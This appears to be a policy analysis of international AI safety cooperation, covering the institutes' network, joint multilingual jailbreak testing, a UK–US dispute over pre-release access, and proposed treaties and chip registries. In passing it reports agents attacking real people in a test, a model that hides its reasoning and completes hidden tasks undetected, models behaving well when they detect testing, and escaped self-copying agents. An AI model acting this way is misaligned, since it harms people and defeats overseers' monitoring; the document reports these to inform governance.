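The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, whose developers make the strongest open models, is not a member.

The Network can't require developers to share a model, fix it or delay its release. It gets access to unreleased models only if a member can arrange it, and even UK AISI depends on developers' consent. The EU has legal powers over developers under its own law, but the other members can't use them.

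In December 2025 members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The announcement describes testing mainly as a way to build public trust so that more people will use AI. Like the British and American institutes, the Network dropped "safety" from its name. The change probably did little harm to security, since the Network had focused on testing methods from the start.

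### What the joint tests found

Members ran three joint exercises before the change of name.

| Date | Who led it | What they tested | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain and Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on general knowledge, invented facts and use of several languages | Small differences in method can change a model's score |
| February 2025 | Singapore | Two open-weight models in ten languages | Safeguards vary with the language and the type of harm |
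| July 2025 | Singapore and Britain | AI agents, on leaking data, fraud and hacking | Testers need better methods for agents before they can compare results |

The February exercise is the most relevant to misuse. Testers from nine members translated more than 6,000 prompts into languages including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Models sometimes refused a request in one language but helped with it in another. A developer that tests its safeguards only in English can therefore miss a weakness that a bilingual attacker could find.

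The testers had both people and an AI model grade the answers, and the two did not always agree on what counted as a failure. Poor translation added to the problem, because a literal translation can lose the meaning that made a prompt harmful. An institute that relied on automatic grading could report that a model was safe in Kiswahili when the grader had misinterpreted the answers.

These exercises were unlikely to make the tested models more secure. Llama 3.1 and the two models in the February exercise were free to download, so their developers could not fix copies people had already downloaded. The lessons could still help with later models. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists testing in different languages and cultures among eight principles that members now agree on.

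Some developers already test in several languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports tests of single harmful requests in seven languages. Only four (English, French, Korean and Mandarin) were among the Network's ten. Anthropic may have chosen its languages for commercial reasons, so the overlap is no evidence that the Network influenced Anthropic.

### Agreeing on how to test

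The Network completed its first best-practice guidance in 2026, when members met in Seoul alongside a machine learning conference. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guidance is for third-party evaluators, meaning testers outside the company that built the model. It covers how to:

- define what a test is for and choose a suitable benchmark
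- make results from different testers comparable
- improve the test set-up until it brings out what the model can really do
- keep logs, track results and fix common errors.

Comparable testing methods matter because the same model can get very different scores under different methods. Suppose a model completes a hacking task in 20% of attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will report a success rate of 20%. Another who allows ten attempts and counts any success will report about 89% (1 − 0.8^10) if the attempts are independent. A government that saw only these two figures might think they came from very different models.

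Testers also need to get the best performance they can out of a model, because a criminal who prefers one model has plenty of time to tune an attack to it. A test without such tuning may understate the danger, and UK AISI suspects that its own tests of open models did.

After San Diego, members still disagreed about what evaluators should share. Openness lets others check a result, but a detailed account of a jailbreak can teach people to use it. In a paper that accompanied the guidance, Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be as transparent as possible about their aims and methods but withhold jailbreak details and sensitive data on hacking or weapons. France's institute advised testers with few resources to begin with quick tests and go deeper only where they see a warning sign. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems as well as the models inside them. That approach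 suits cases like ChatGPT Agent, where the flaws were in the product around the model.

The guidance is useful, especially for a small institute starting from nothing, but all four of its subjects are about method. Better methods improve security only if someone uses them to find a flaw and the developer then fixes it. The Network plans to work next on tests of AI agents, where members have the most to learn from UK AISI's July accident.

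The joint exercises also did not cover protection against model theft. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of UK AISI, told The Guardian in October that AI companies could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Governments have good reasons not to discuss a company's defences in a group of ten members, but they could still develop common ways to test those defences without sharing the results.

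### Britain and the United States

Cooperation between two countries has involved developers more directly. In April 2024 Britain and the United States agreed to run joint tests and exchange staff. Late that year their institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, looking at biology, hacking and software development. They shared the results with the companies, which could still act on them.

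The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet also covered its safeguards, and testers got past them in most cases using known jailbreaks. That was a useful warning, but no public record shows what Anthropic changed because of it. The repairs of 2025 are much better evidence, though each institute still did much of its work separately. Working with the same companies probably helped the institutes avoid duplicating work, but the repairs don't show how much of the gain came from the agreement between their governments.

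In July 2026 the two institutes jointly assessed Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Defenders learned from the assessment what to expect from the model, but neither government could stop Moonshot from publishing the weights.

| Joint work | Did the results reach the developer in time to act? | Known effect on a product |
|---|---|---|
| Network exercises, 2024–25 | No, for the open models, which people had already downloaded | None |
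| UK–US tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, 2024 | Yes | Not public |
| UK and US work with OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Yes | Several repairs |
| UK–US assessment of Kimi K3, 2026 | Published shortly before the deadline for releasing the weights | None known |

Britain added agreements with Germany and Australia in 2026. Australia is already in the Network, while Germany takes part only through the EU. Such agreements can bring in more researchers and spread good methods, but neither country has authority over OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Germany and Australia can't replace Britain's access to an American developer's models if that developer stops sharing them.

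### The dispute over British access

In September 2026, Anthropic did not give UK AISI its newest model before release, although similar American organisations had access, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out.

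| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations only |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, which UK AISI tested at about this time |
| 22 September | Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5; OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna |
| 24 September | Politico reports the White House's request to hold back new models |
| 25 September | A British official confirms the report |
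| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed its decision |
| 23 October | UK AISI and Anthropic publish parallel reports on the July incident |

The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that a senior official told Politico the administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing new models with partners. The official also gave as a reason that "they're American companies", and said the same policy had applied to every new frontier model.

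The first reason makes some sense, because a model that is good at hacking can find flaws in American networks, and the United States may want to fix those before anyone abroad has the model. But UK AISI receives models to test them and reports its findings to the developer. Testing by one close ally seems to pose a small risk to American systems compared with the model's eventual release.

The claim about a consistent policy is harder to accept. Ticong (2026) points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that UK AISI was allowed to test Mythos 5 even though the US government had restricted the model to selected American organisations. The institute also had access to Astra in early September. Perhaps the policy was newer than the official implied, or officials had not applied it to everyone.

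The White House official's reported explanation was about who should go first. The White House could instead have cited UK AISI's accident in July, in which Mythos 5 agents attacked real people. A government might reasonably want proof of better containment before giving the same testers a stronger model.

Anthropic explained its position only briefly when it released Mythos 5.1, saying that it was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access as quickly as possible. It later declined to comment to Politico. The White House's request became public more than three weeks after the release, so it isn't publicly known whether Anthropic was following an early version of the request or decided on its own. Either way, the company had good reason to be careful after losing two models to export controls in June.

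British officials avoided criticising the company in public. The Cabinet Office said that UK AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with developers including Anthropic. People who spoke to the Financial Times said the decision caused private concern in Whitehall and at the institute. Their main worry is understandable, because a tester who gets a model after launch can still find flaws, but too late for the developer to change the safeguards before customers use it.

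### What Britain missed

Mythos 5.1 was a particularly bad model for the institute to miss. In Anthropic's tests, it built working attacks on an old version of the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 221 for Mythos 5. Anthropic also found that it was among the company's most capable models at controlling what its written reasoning reveals and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

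Mythos 5.1 seemed to behave better than Mythos 5. In Anthropic's simulations, it took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80%, Ticong reports. Anthropic cautioned that the test does not predict what the model will do in the real world. Newer models may also behave well partly because they detect that they are being tested, so a second opinion from UK AISI would have been valuable. The institute had seen Mythos 5 misbehave in a real setting and had the experience to check whether the improvement was genuine.

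Outside testers examined the model before Anthropic released it. METR tested its ability to speed up AI research, and private companies attacked the safeguards on Fable 5.1, the public version of the same model. Testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking the safeguards and found no universal jailbreak. This good result makes the loss of one more tester less serious. But Anthropic pays these companies under contract, while UK AISI reports to a government and publishes findings that developers may not like.

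The institute could also have bought ordinary access to Fable 5.1. It would then have learned what a customer can do with the model, but it would have lacked the inside access that made its work in 2025 so productive.

In a later article, Kelly counts Opus 5.5 as the second model that Anthropic withheld from the institute that month, but other reports name only Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's two new models had already been on sale for two days when Politico published the request, so it was too late to test them before release.

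### How access returned

The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports that American developers could again give Britain early access to their models without coming into conflict with the administration. According to Butcher, the change followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Two days earlier, President Trump's new AI task force had said developers must report security incidents, so the White House may also have taken a stricter view of AI risks in general.

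The break lasted 17 days counting from the first report of the request, but 40 days passed between the release of Mythos 5.1 and the reported reversal. The practical damage was limited because some work continued throughout. UK AISI published its findings on Astra on 28 September, and later that autumn it worked on the July incident in parallel with Anthropic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on the same day as the institute's report. By December the institute had also tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off.

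The episode is more worrying for what it suggests about future access. UK AISI needs a developer's consent, and the developer needs the US government to at least tolerate the arrangement. No treaty or contract protects it, so a phone call could end it again. Britain got its access back because it is a close US ally and companies find its institute useful. Few other countries have both advantages. In May, European governments were still seeking access to models like Mythos for their own security tests, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026).

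A British law requiring access before release would help only in part. It would give a company a legal reason to refuse an informal request from the White House, but it would not override an American export-control order like the one in June. Faced with such an order, the company would have to stay out of the British market or break one country's law, and Britain could be left unable to use the model or test it.

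The dispute also weakens the case for relying on a single expert institute, because every country that uses UK AISI's findings loses out when the institute is denied access. CAISI can test American models without foreign consent, but it publishes less about their flaws than UK AISI does.

### Which summit promises were kept?

Summit declarations contain many general statements about safe and trustworthy AI. Only a few are specific enough to check, and fewer still concern theft, misuse or escaped agents.

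| Summit | Promise | Kept by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Governments and companies will work together to test models before release | Partly; common for leading American models, but voluntary |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Scientists will write a shared assessment of AI risks | Yes, in the *International AI Safety Report* |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Governments will link their safety institutes | Yes, through the Network |
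| Seoul, May 2024 | Governments will work towards shared thresholds for severe risk | No common thresholds |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Companies will publish safety frameworks by February 2025 | Partly |
| Paris, February 2025 | No major new promise on frontier security | – |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Companies will share data on how people use AI and improve tests in more languages | Too early to judge; mostly of indirect value for security |

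Governments were best at keeping promises to meet, write and exchange information, which took little effort and didn't require anyone to slow down. The promise to work on shared thresholds was harder to keep because it required countries to agree on which capabilities are too dangerous, and they still haven't. The EU and South Korea set different compute thresholds, and the American benchmark is secret.

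The company commitments made in Seoul are the most important for security. Sixteen companies signed at first and four more joined later. They promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, defining what level of risk they would consider intolerable and explaining how they would stay below it. They also promised to protect unreleased weights against outsiders and insiders, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below their own limit.

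In December 2025, METR compared the published policies of 12 companies, all of which had signed in Seoul. These companies made up 60% of the signatories, ten months after the deadline. This is a respectable result for a voluntary promise, and the published policies let the public notice when a company changed its policy.

Companies have been less consistent in keeping the promise to stop. The Future of Life Institute found that four developers had weakened or dropped their promises to pause, and all four had signed the Seoul commitments, directly or through a parent company. The commitments let each company set its own limit and do not prevent it from moving that limit when a model gets close.

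Z.ai, then known as Zhipu AI, was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories of the Seoul commitments. It was not among the 12 companies with a published policy in December 2025. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, which was in the spirit of the commitments, but the model's safeguards remained weak. The commitments did not specify how well safeguards must work, so Z.ai could release the model without clearly violating them.

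### Talks between Washington and Beijing

China signed the Bletchley declaration, which recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The United States and China held their first official talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024, but reached no joint agreement. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials objected to American restrictions, including limits on chips.

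In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement addresses a very serious danger, but it does nothing to protect model weights, prevent jailbreaks or contain an agent in a company's test environment. Neither side gave the other a way to check that it was complying.

AI was likely to be on the agenda again when President Trump travelled to Beijing in May 2026. A source in the technology industry told Axios that the administration might wait for the outcome before deciding on its own AI policy. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 less than three weeks later. When Xi visited Washington in September, neither leader agreed to slow development. Both governments still have reasons to discuss smaller steps. For example, warning each other about an escaped AI agent that was attacking systems in both countries would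 not require either to give up any of its lead.

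## What stronger international arrangements are proposed, and could they work?

If the United States and China promised to warn each other about escaped AI agents, the promise would not restrict how either country develops AI. Four other proposals would require more. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a regime for advanced chips, modelled on the one for nuclear technology. Mengesha wants companies and governments to file emergency plans in advance, and the World Internet Conference wants shared testing, verification and incident reporting. OpenAI's leaders want developers to agree on limits to AI's capability.

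| Proposal | Who would join | What they would promise | How others would check | Security it would help most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's four institutions | Governments, and through them developers and data centres | To regulate large training runs and sell advanced chips only to countries that do the same | Chip registry, usage reports, inspections | Theft protection and containment |
| Mengesha's registry | Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies | To act in an emergency as they said they would | Reviews, drills, forfeited bonds | Containment |
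| World Internet Conference's mechanisms | Governments, companies, testers and international bodies | To compare tests, open safety promises to checks and report incidents | Records, repeat tests, perhaps checks built into hardware | Misuse resistance and containment |
| OpenAI's limits | Frontier developers | To stay within a capability limit until safeguards are good enough | Not specified | Containment |

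### A regime built on chips

Belfield's sequence starts with domestic law. A developer would notify its government before a very large training run, and later might have to submit a risk assessment and wait for approval, as companies already do for rocket launches. Security requirements would rise towards RAND's highest levels, with help from intelligence agencies. Auditors would check how the biggest data centres use their chips, and regulators could eventually block a model's release.

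An international agency would then harmonise these national rules and monitor whether countries enforce them. Belfield expects it to grow out of the Network and the AI summits, starting with joint tests and progressing to trial inspections of data centres. A Secure Chips Agreement would put pressure on countries to take part, because those without certified rules could not import advanced chips. Each chip would have an identity number in a registry, so inspectors could track it from owner to owner.

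The last institution is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and their companies would train the largest models at heavily guarded sites. Thieves would have fewer targets, but a successful theft would do more damage. China might also see the project as an attempt to win the AI race, although Belfield hopes for agreements with adversaries at the end.

The plan assumes that progress will keep depending on ever more computation, and Belfield accepts that large gains in efficiency would weaken the case for it. The 2024 paper projected that a run of 2 × 10^29 operations would be possible by 2030, in a data centre using 5 gigawatts. But most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed less than a thousandth of that computation. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of 2023, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training, so a run of 10^26 operations would take about 32,000 of them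 three months. A run of 10^25 would need about 3,200 in the same time, few enough to fit in an ordinary commercial data centre, which inspectors could miss much more easily than a 5-gigawatt site.

A serious developer would still be hard to hide, because it also needs chips to run experiments and serve customers. The regime would be better at finding large AI programmes than individual dangerous models.

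### Emergency plans filed in advance

Mengesha's registry is for cases where prevention has failed. A public authority would keep a library of emergency scenarios chosen by an independent panel. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. One scenario might be a model that has copied itself out of its developer's systems but has not managed to improve itself. Mengesha finds that current company policies have no explicit trigger for such a case.

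The authority would look for gaps between the plans. A good plan could earn a company government contracts, access to public computing power or lighter regulation. A company that ignored its own trigger could forfeit a bond.

If UK AISI had filed a plan promising to notify developers promptly, OpenAI might have learned of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions in the July test within a day instead of six. A single government could also set up a registry without waiting for a treaty.

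However, companies have reason to resist because, as Mengesha acknowledges, vague commitments preserve their bargaining power with regulators and competitors. The bond could make commitments vaguer, since a company with money at stake will want triggers that are open to interpretation. Someone outside the company would therefore have to decide when a trigger has been met. Lighter regulation also seems a poor reward for a plan, because a well-written plan is weak evidence that a company can carry it out.

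### Shared tests, checks and incident reports

The World Internet Conference's proposal would connect institutions that mostly exist already. Testers would begin by exchanging methods and running joint evaluations, and governments would only gradually accept one another's results.

Verification would have three levels. First, reviewers would compare a company's safety promises with its records. Second, testers would examine how its models behave, including after a repair. The third level would use technical evidence, such as hardware that can prove what it has run, but the World Internet Conference suggests only exploring this.

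Countries would report incidents and near misses using common fields, and name specialists whom other countries could contact about them. They would also hold joint exercises, as the World Health Organization (WHO) did for disease outbreaks in April 2026 with Polaris II.

China could join without accepting Western rules because the proposal allows different systems of governance to coexist. This is an advantage because so many strong open models are Chinese. The proposal recommends releasing open models in phases according to their capabilities and potential for misuse. But it doesn't specify which test result should stop a release, and it sets no penalty for a government or company that ignores the proposal. It also leaves out military AI, where distrust is probably greatest.

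### Limits on capability

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman (30 November 2026), proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But OpenAI has not said where that limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

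Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses this as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a fair reading of the text, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had gone further in September. Mink writes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that Pachocki wanted mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies.

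OpenAI proposes to measure capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

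A minimum perplexity would not restrict much of what makes models capable. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had about the same perplexity as GPT-4, which was released almost three years earlier. A limit at GPT-4's level would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025, which came mostly from later stages of training.

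In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the same effect in open models. Models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If this holds for closed models, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress by less, because developers would put more effort into the later stages.

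Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, with a total loss of 2,000, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800. The first has a perplexity of e^2, or about 7.4, and the second e^2.5, or about 12.2. Measuring loss per character would correct for the different token counts, but not for differences in what the models trained on.

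Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but objected that it leaves out much of a model's ability, that companies could game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers other measures: how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These relate more directly to the danger of losing control of AI, but would be harder to turn into one limit for every company.

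A useful limit has to cover unreleased models, whatever measure it uses. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's loss curve includes three unreleased models from August, September and November, and the November model is well ahead of Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model.

### Nuclear inspection, disease reporting and aviation

Nuclear inspection works largely because inspectors can count nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb. Countries declare their material, and inspectors use measurements, seals and cameras to check that none has gone missing. These checks did not reveal Iraq's secret programme before the 1991 Gulf War, so in 1997 the agency adopted stronger inspection powers for countries willing to accept them.

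AI chips are countable too, and their supply is easier to control. Belfield notes that many steps in making them depend on only one to three companies, while each type of nuclear-related equipment under export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Counting chips could show who is able to train a frontier model, but not who has one, because model weights, unlike plutonium, can be copied. A thief can copy them without anything going missing, and nobody can count the copies of a model that anyone may download.

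The nuclear regime is also a poor precedent for inspecting the United States and China, the leading AI powers. Its main treaty requires full inspections only of countries without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers, whose position is most like that of the United States and China in AI, accept limited inspections voluntarily.

Disease reporting depends less on inspection. The International Health Regulations require a government to notify the WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international emergency. The WHO can also ask governments about outbreaks it hears of from other sources, which makes hiding one less useful. Early warning benefits all countries but may harm the one that gives it. After South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, many countries restricted travel from southern Africa within days.

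AI companies face the same conflict, since a company that reports an escaped agent may be sued. They can also hide more, because a theft of model weights may never become public, while an outbreak eventually fills hospitals.

Under international aviation rules, the purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. The country where a crash happens normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed, built and operated the aircraft can take part. This works partly because a crash is hard to hide, and every airline loses if people become afraid to fly.

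Aviation accident investigation is probably the best model for handling containment failures. Like airlines, AI developers suffer from one another's accidents and can learn from them, as Anthropic did when it searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure. But AI accidents are less visible than plane crashes. Anthropic, for example, overlooked one break-in for about seven months. A similar system for AI would therefore need compulsory logs and monitoring before investigators could do much.

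### Distrust between the United States and China

Rival countries have accepted inspections before. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union each stationed inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories to check what came out. Inspectors might similarly track a data centre's chips and electricity use without examining its models. This would be harder than identifying missiles, because a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one serving customers.

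Access to chips is the strongest incentive the United States could offer China in return for inspections. But the United States would have to give up part of its lead, and the offer will lose value as China makes better chips of its own.

Sharing warnings about accidents requires much less trust. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted a convention requiring prompt notice of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. The United States, the Soviet Union and China signed it. A similar convention for AI could require notice of escaped agents, which may attack the country they came from as easily as any other. Cooperation to prevent model theft is less likely, because governments may want to steal each other's models.

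### Checking without exposing secrets

A company that opens its records to inspectors may lose secrets to its competitors. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. This was a partial solution, because METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose when they depended on redacted material.

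Outside evaluation works if people trust the evaluator. Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk staff. But the Chinese government is unlikely to rely on evaluators chosen by an American company, so an international agency would need its own inspectors, acceptable to both sides.

Checks on hardware require less trust. In one method Belfield describes, an auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about the computation. If a company secretly diverts 1% of its chips, 300 random challenges have a 95% chance of reaching at least one diverted chip (1 − 0.99^300). However, the method can't find chips that are missing from the registry, and a slow answer is only a reason to investigate.

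In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that stopping superintelligence would require something like global surveillance, and that even this might not work. Checking a few companies that need large data centres is much less intrusive.

### Would antitrust law forbid an agreement?

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact to hold back better AI models could look like a cartel. Courts may not accept safety as a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would endanger the public.

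Agreements to report incidents or use a common test are easier to defend under antitrust law, because companies can still compete on their products. OpenAI's limits would restrict the products. In Kaplan's account, each developer would adopt the limits individually, which is legally safer because a company is free to slow down on its own. But if companies worked out the limits together and each waited for the others before adopting them, a court could infer an agreement.

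Government involvement reduces the antitrust risk but does not remove it. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that President Trump joined AI executives in signing the White House accord. His support does not change antitrust law, and private parties can sue under it.

Congress could solve most of the antitrust problem by writing the limits into law, so that companies would be following a legal requirement rather than an agreement among themselves. American officials can also sponsor voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act, which gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency did this for medical suppliers during the 2020 pandemic. European competition law would still apply to companies that sell in Europe. Even so, antitrust is probably the easiest of the main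 obstacles for governments to remove.

### Can a treaty keep up?

The IAEA began work in 1957, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not take effect until 1970. UK AISI estimated in 2026 that the length of hacking tasks AI models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If that continues, models will be able to complete tasks about 34 times as long after two years of negotiating an AI treaty, and any limit written into the treaty at the start would be badly out of date.

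A treaty can leave the details to a body that updates them. The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization can adopt a new technical standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard takes effect unless most member countries object. An AI agency with similar powers could replace a failing measure, such as a compute threshold, without countries having to renegotiate the treaty.

Companies can act even faster. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". These decisions needed no treaty, but they don't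 bind anyone else, and each company can reverse its own.

The convention on nuclear accidents that followed Chernobyl took effect within about six months of the disaster because it required little more than that countries warn each other of accidents. A similar agreement on AI incidents could take effect nearly as quickly if governments wanted one. A chip registry would take much longer, and delay makes it harder to set up because inspectors would have to trace every chip already sold without being registered.
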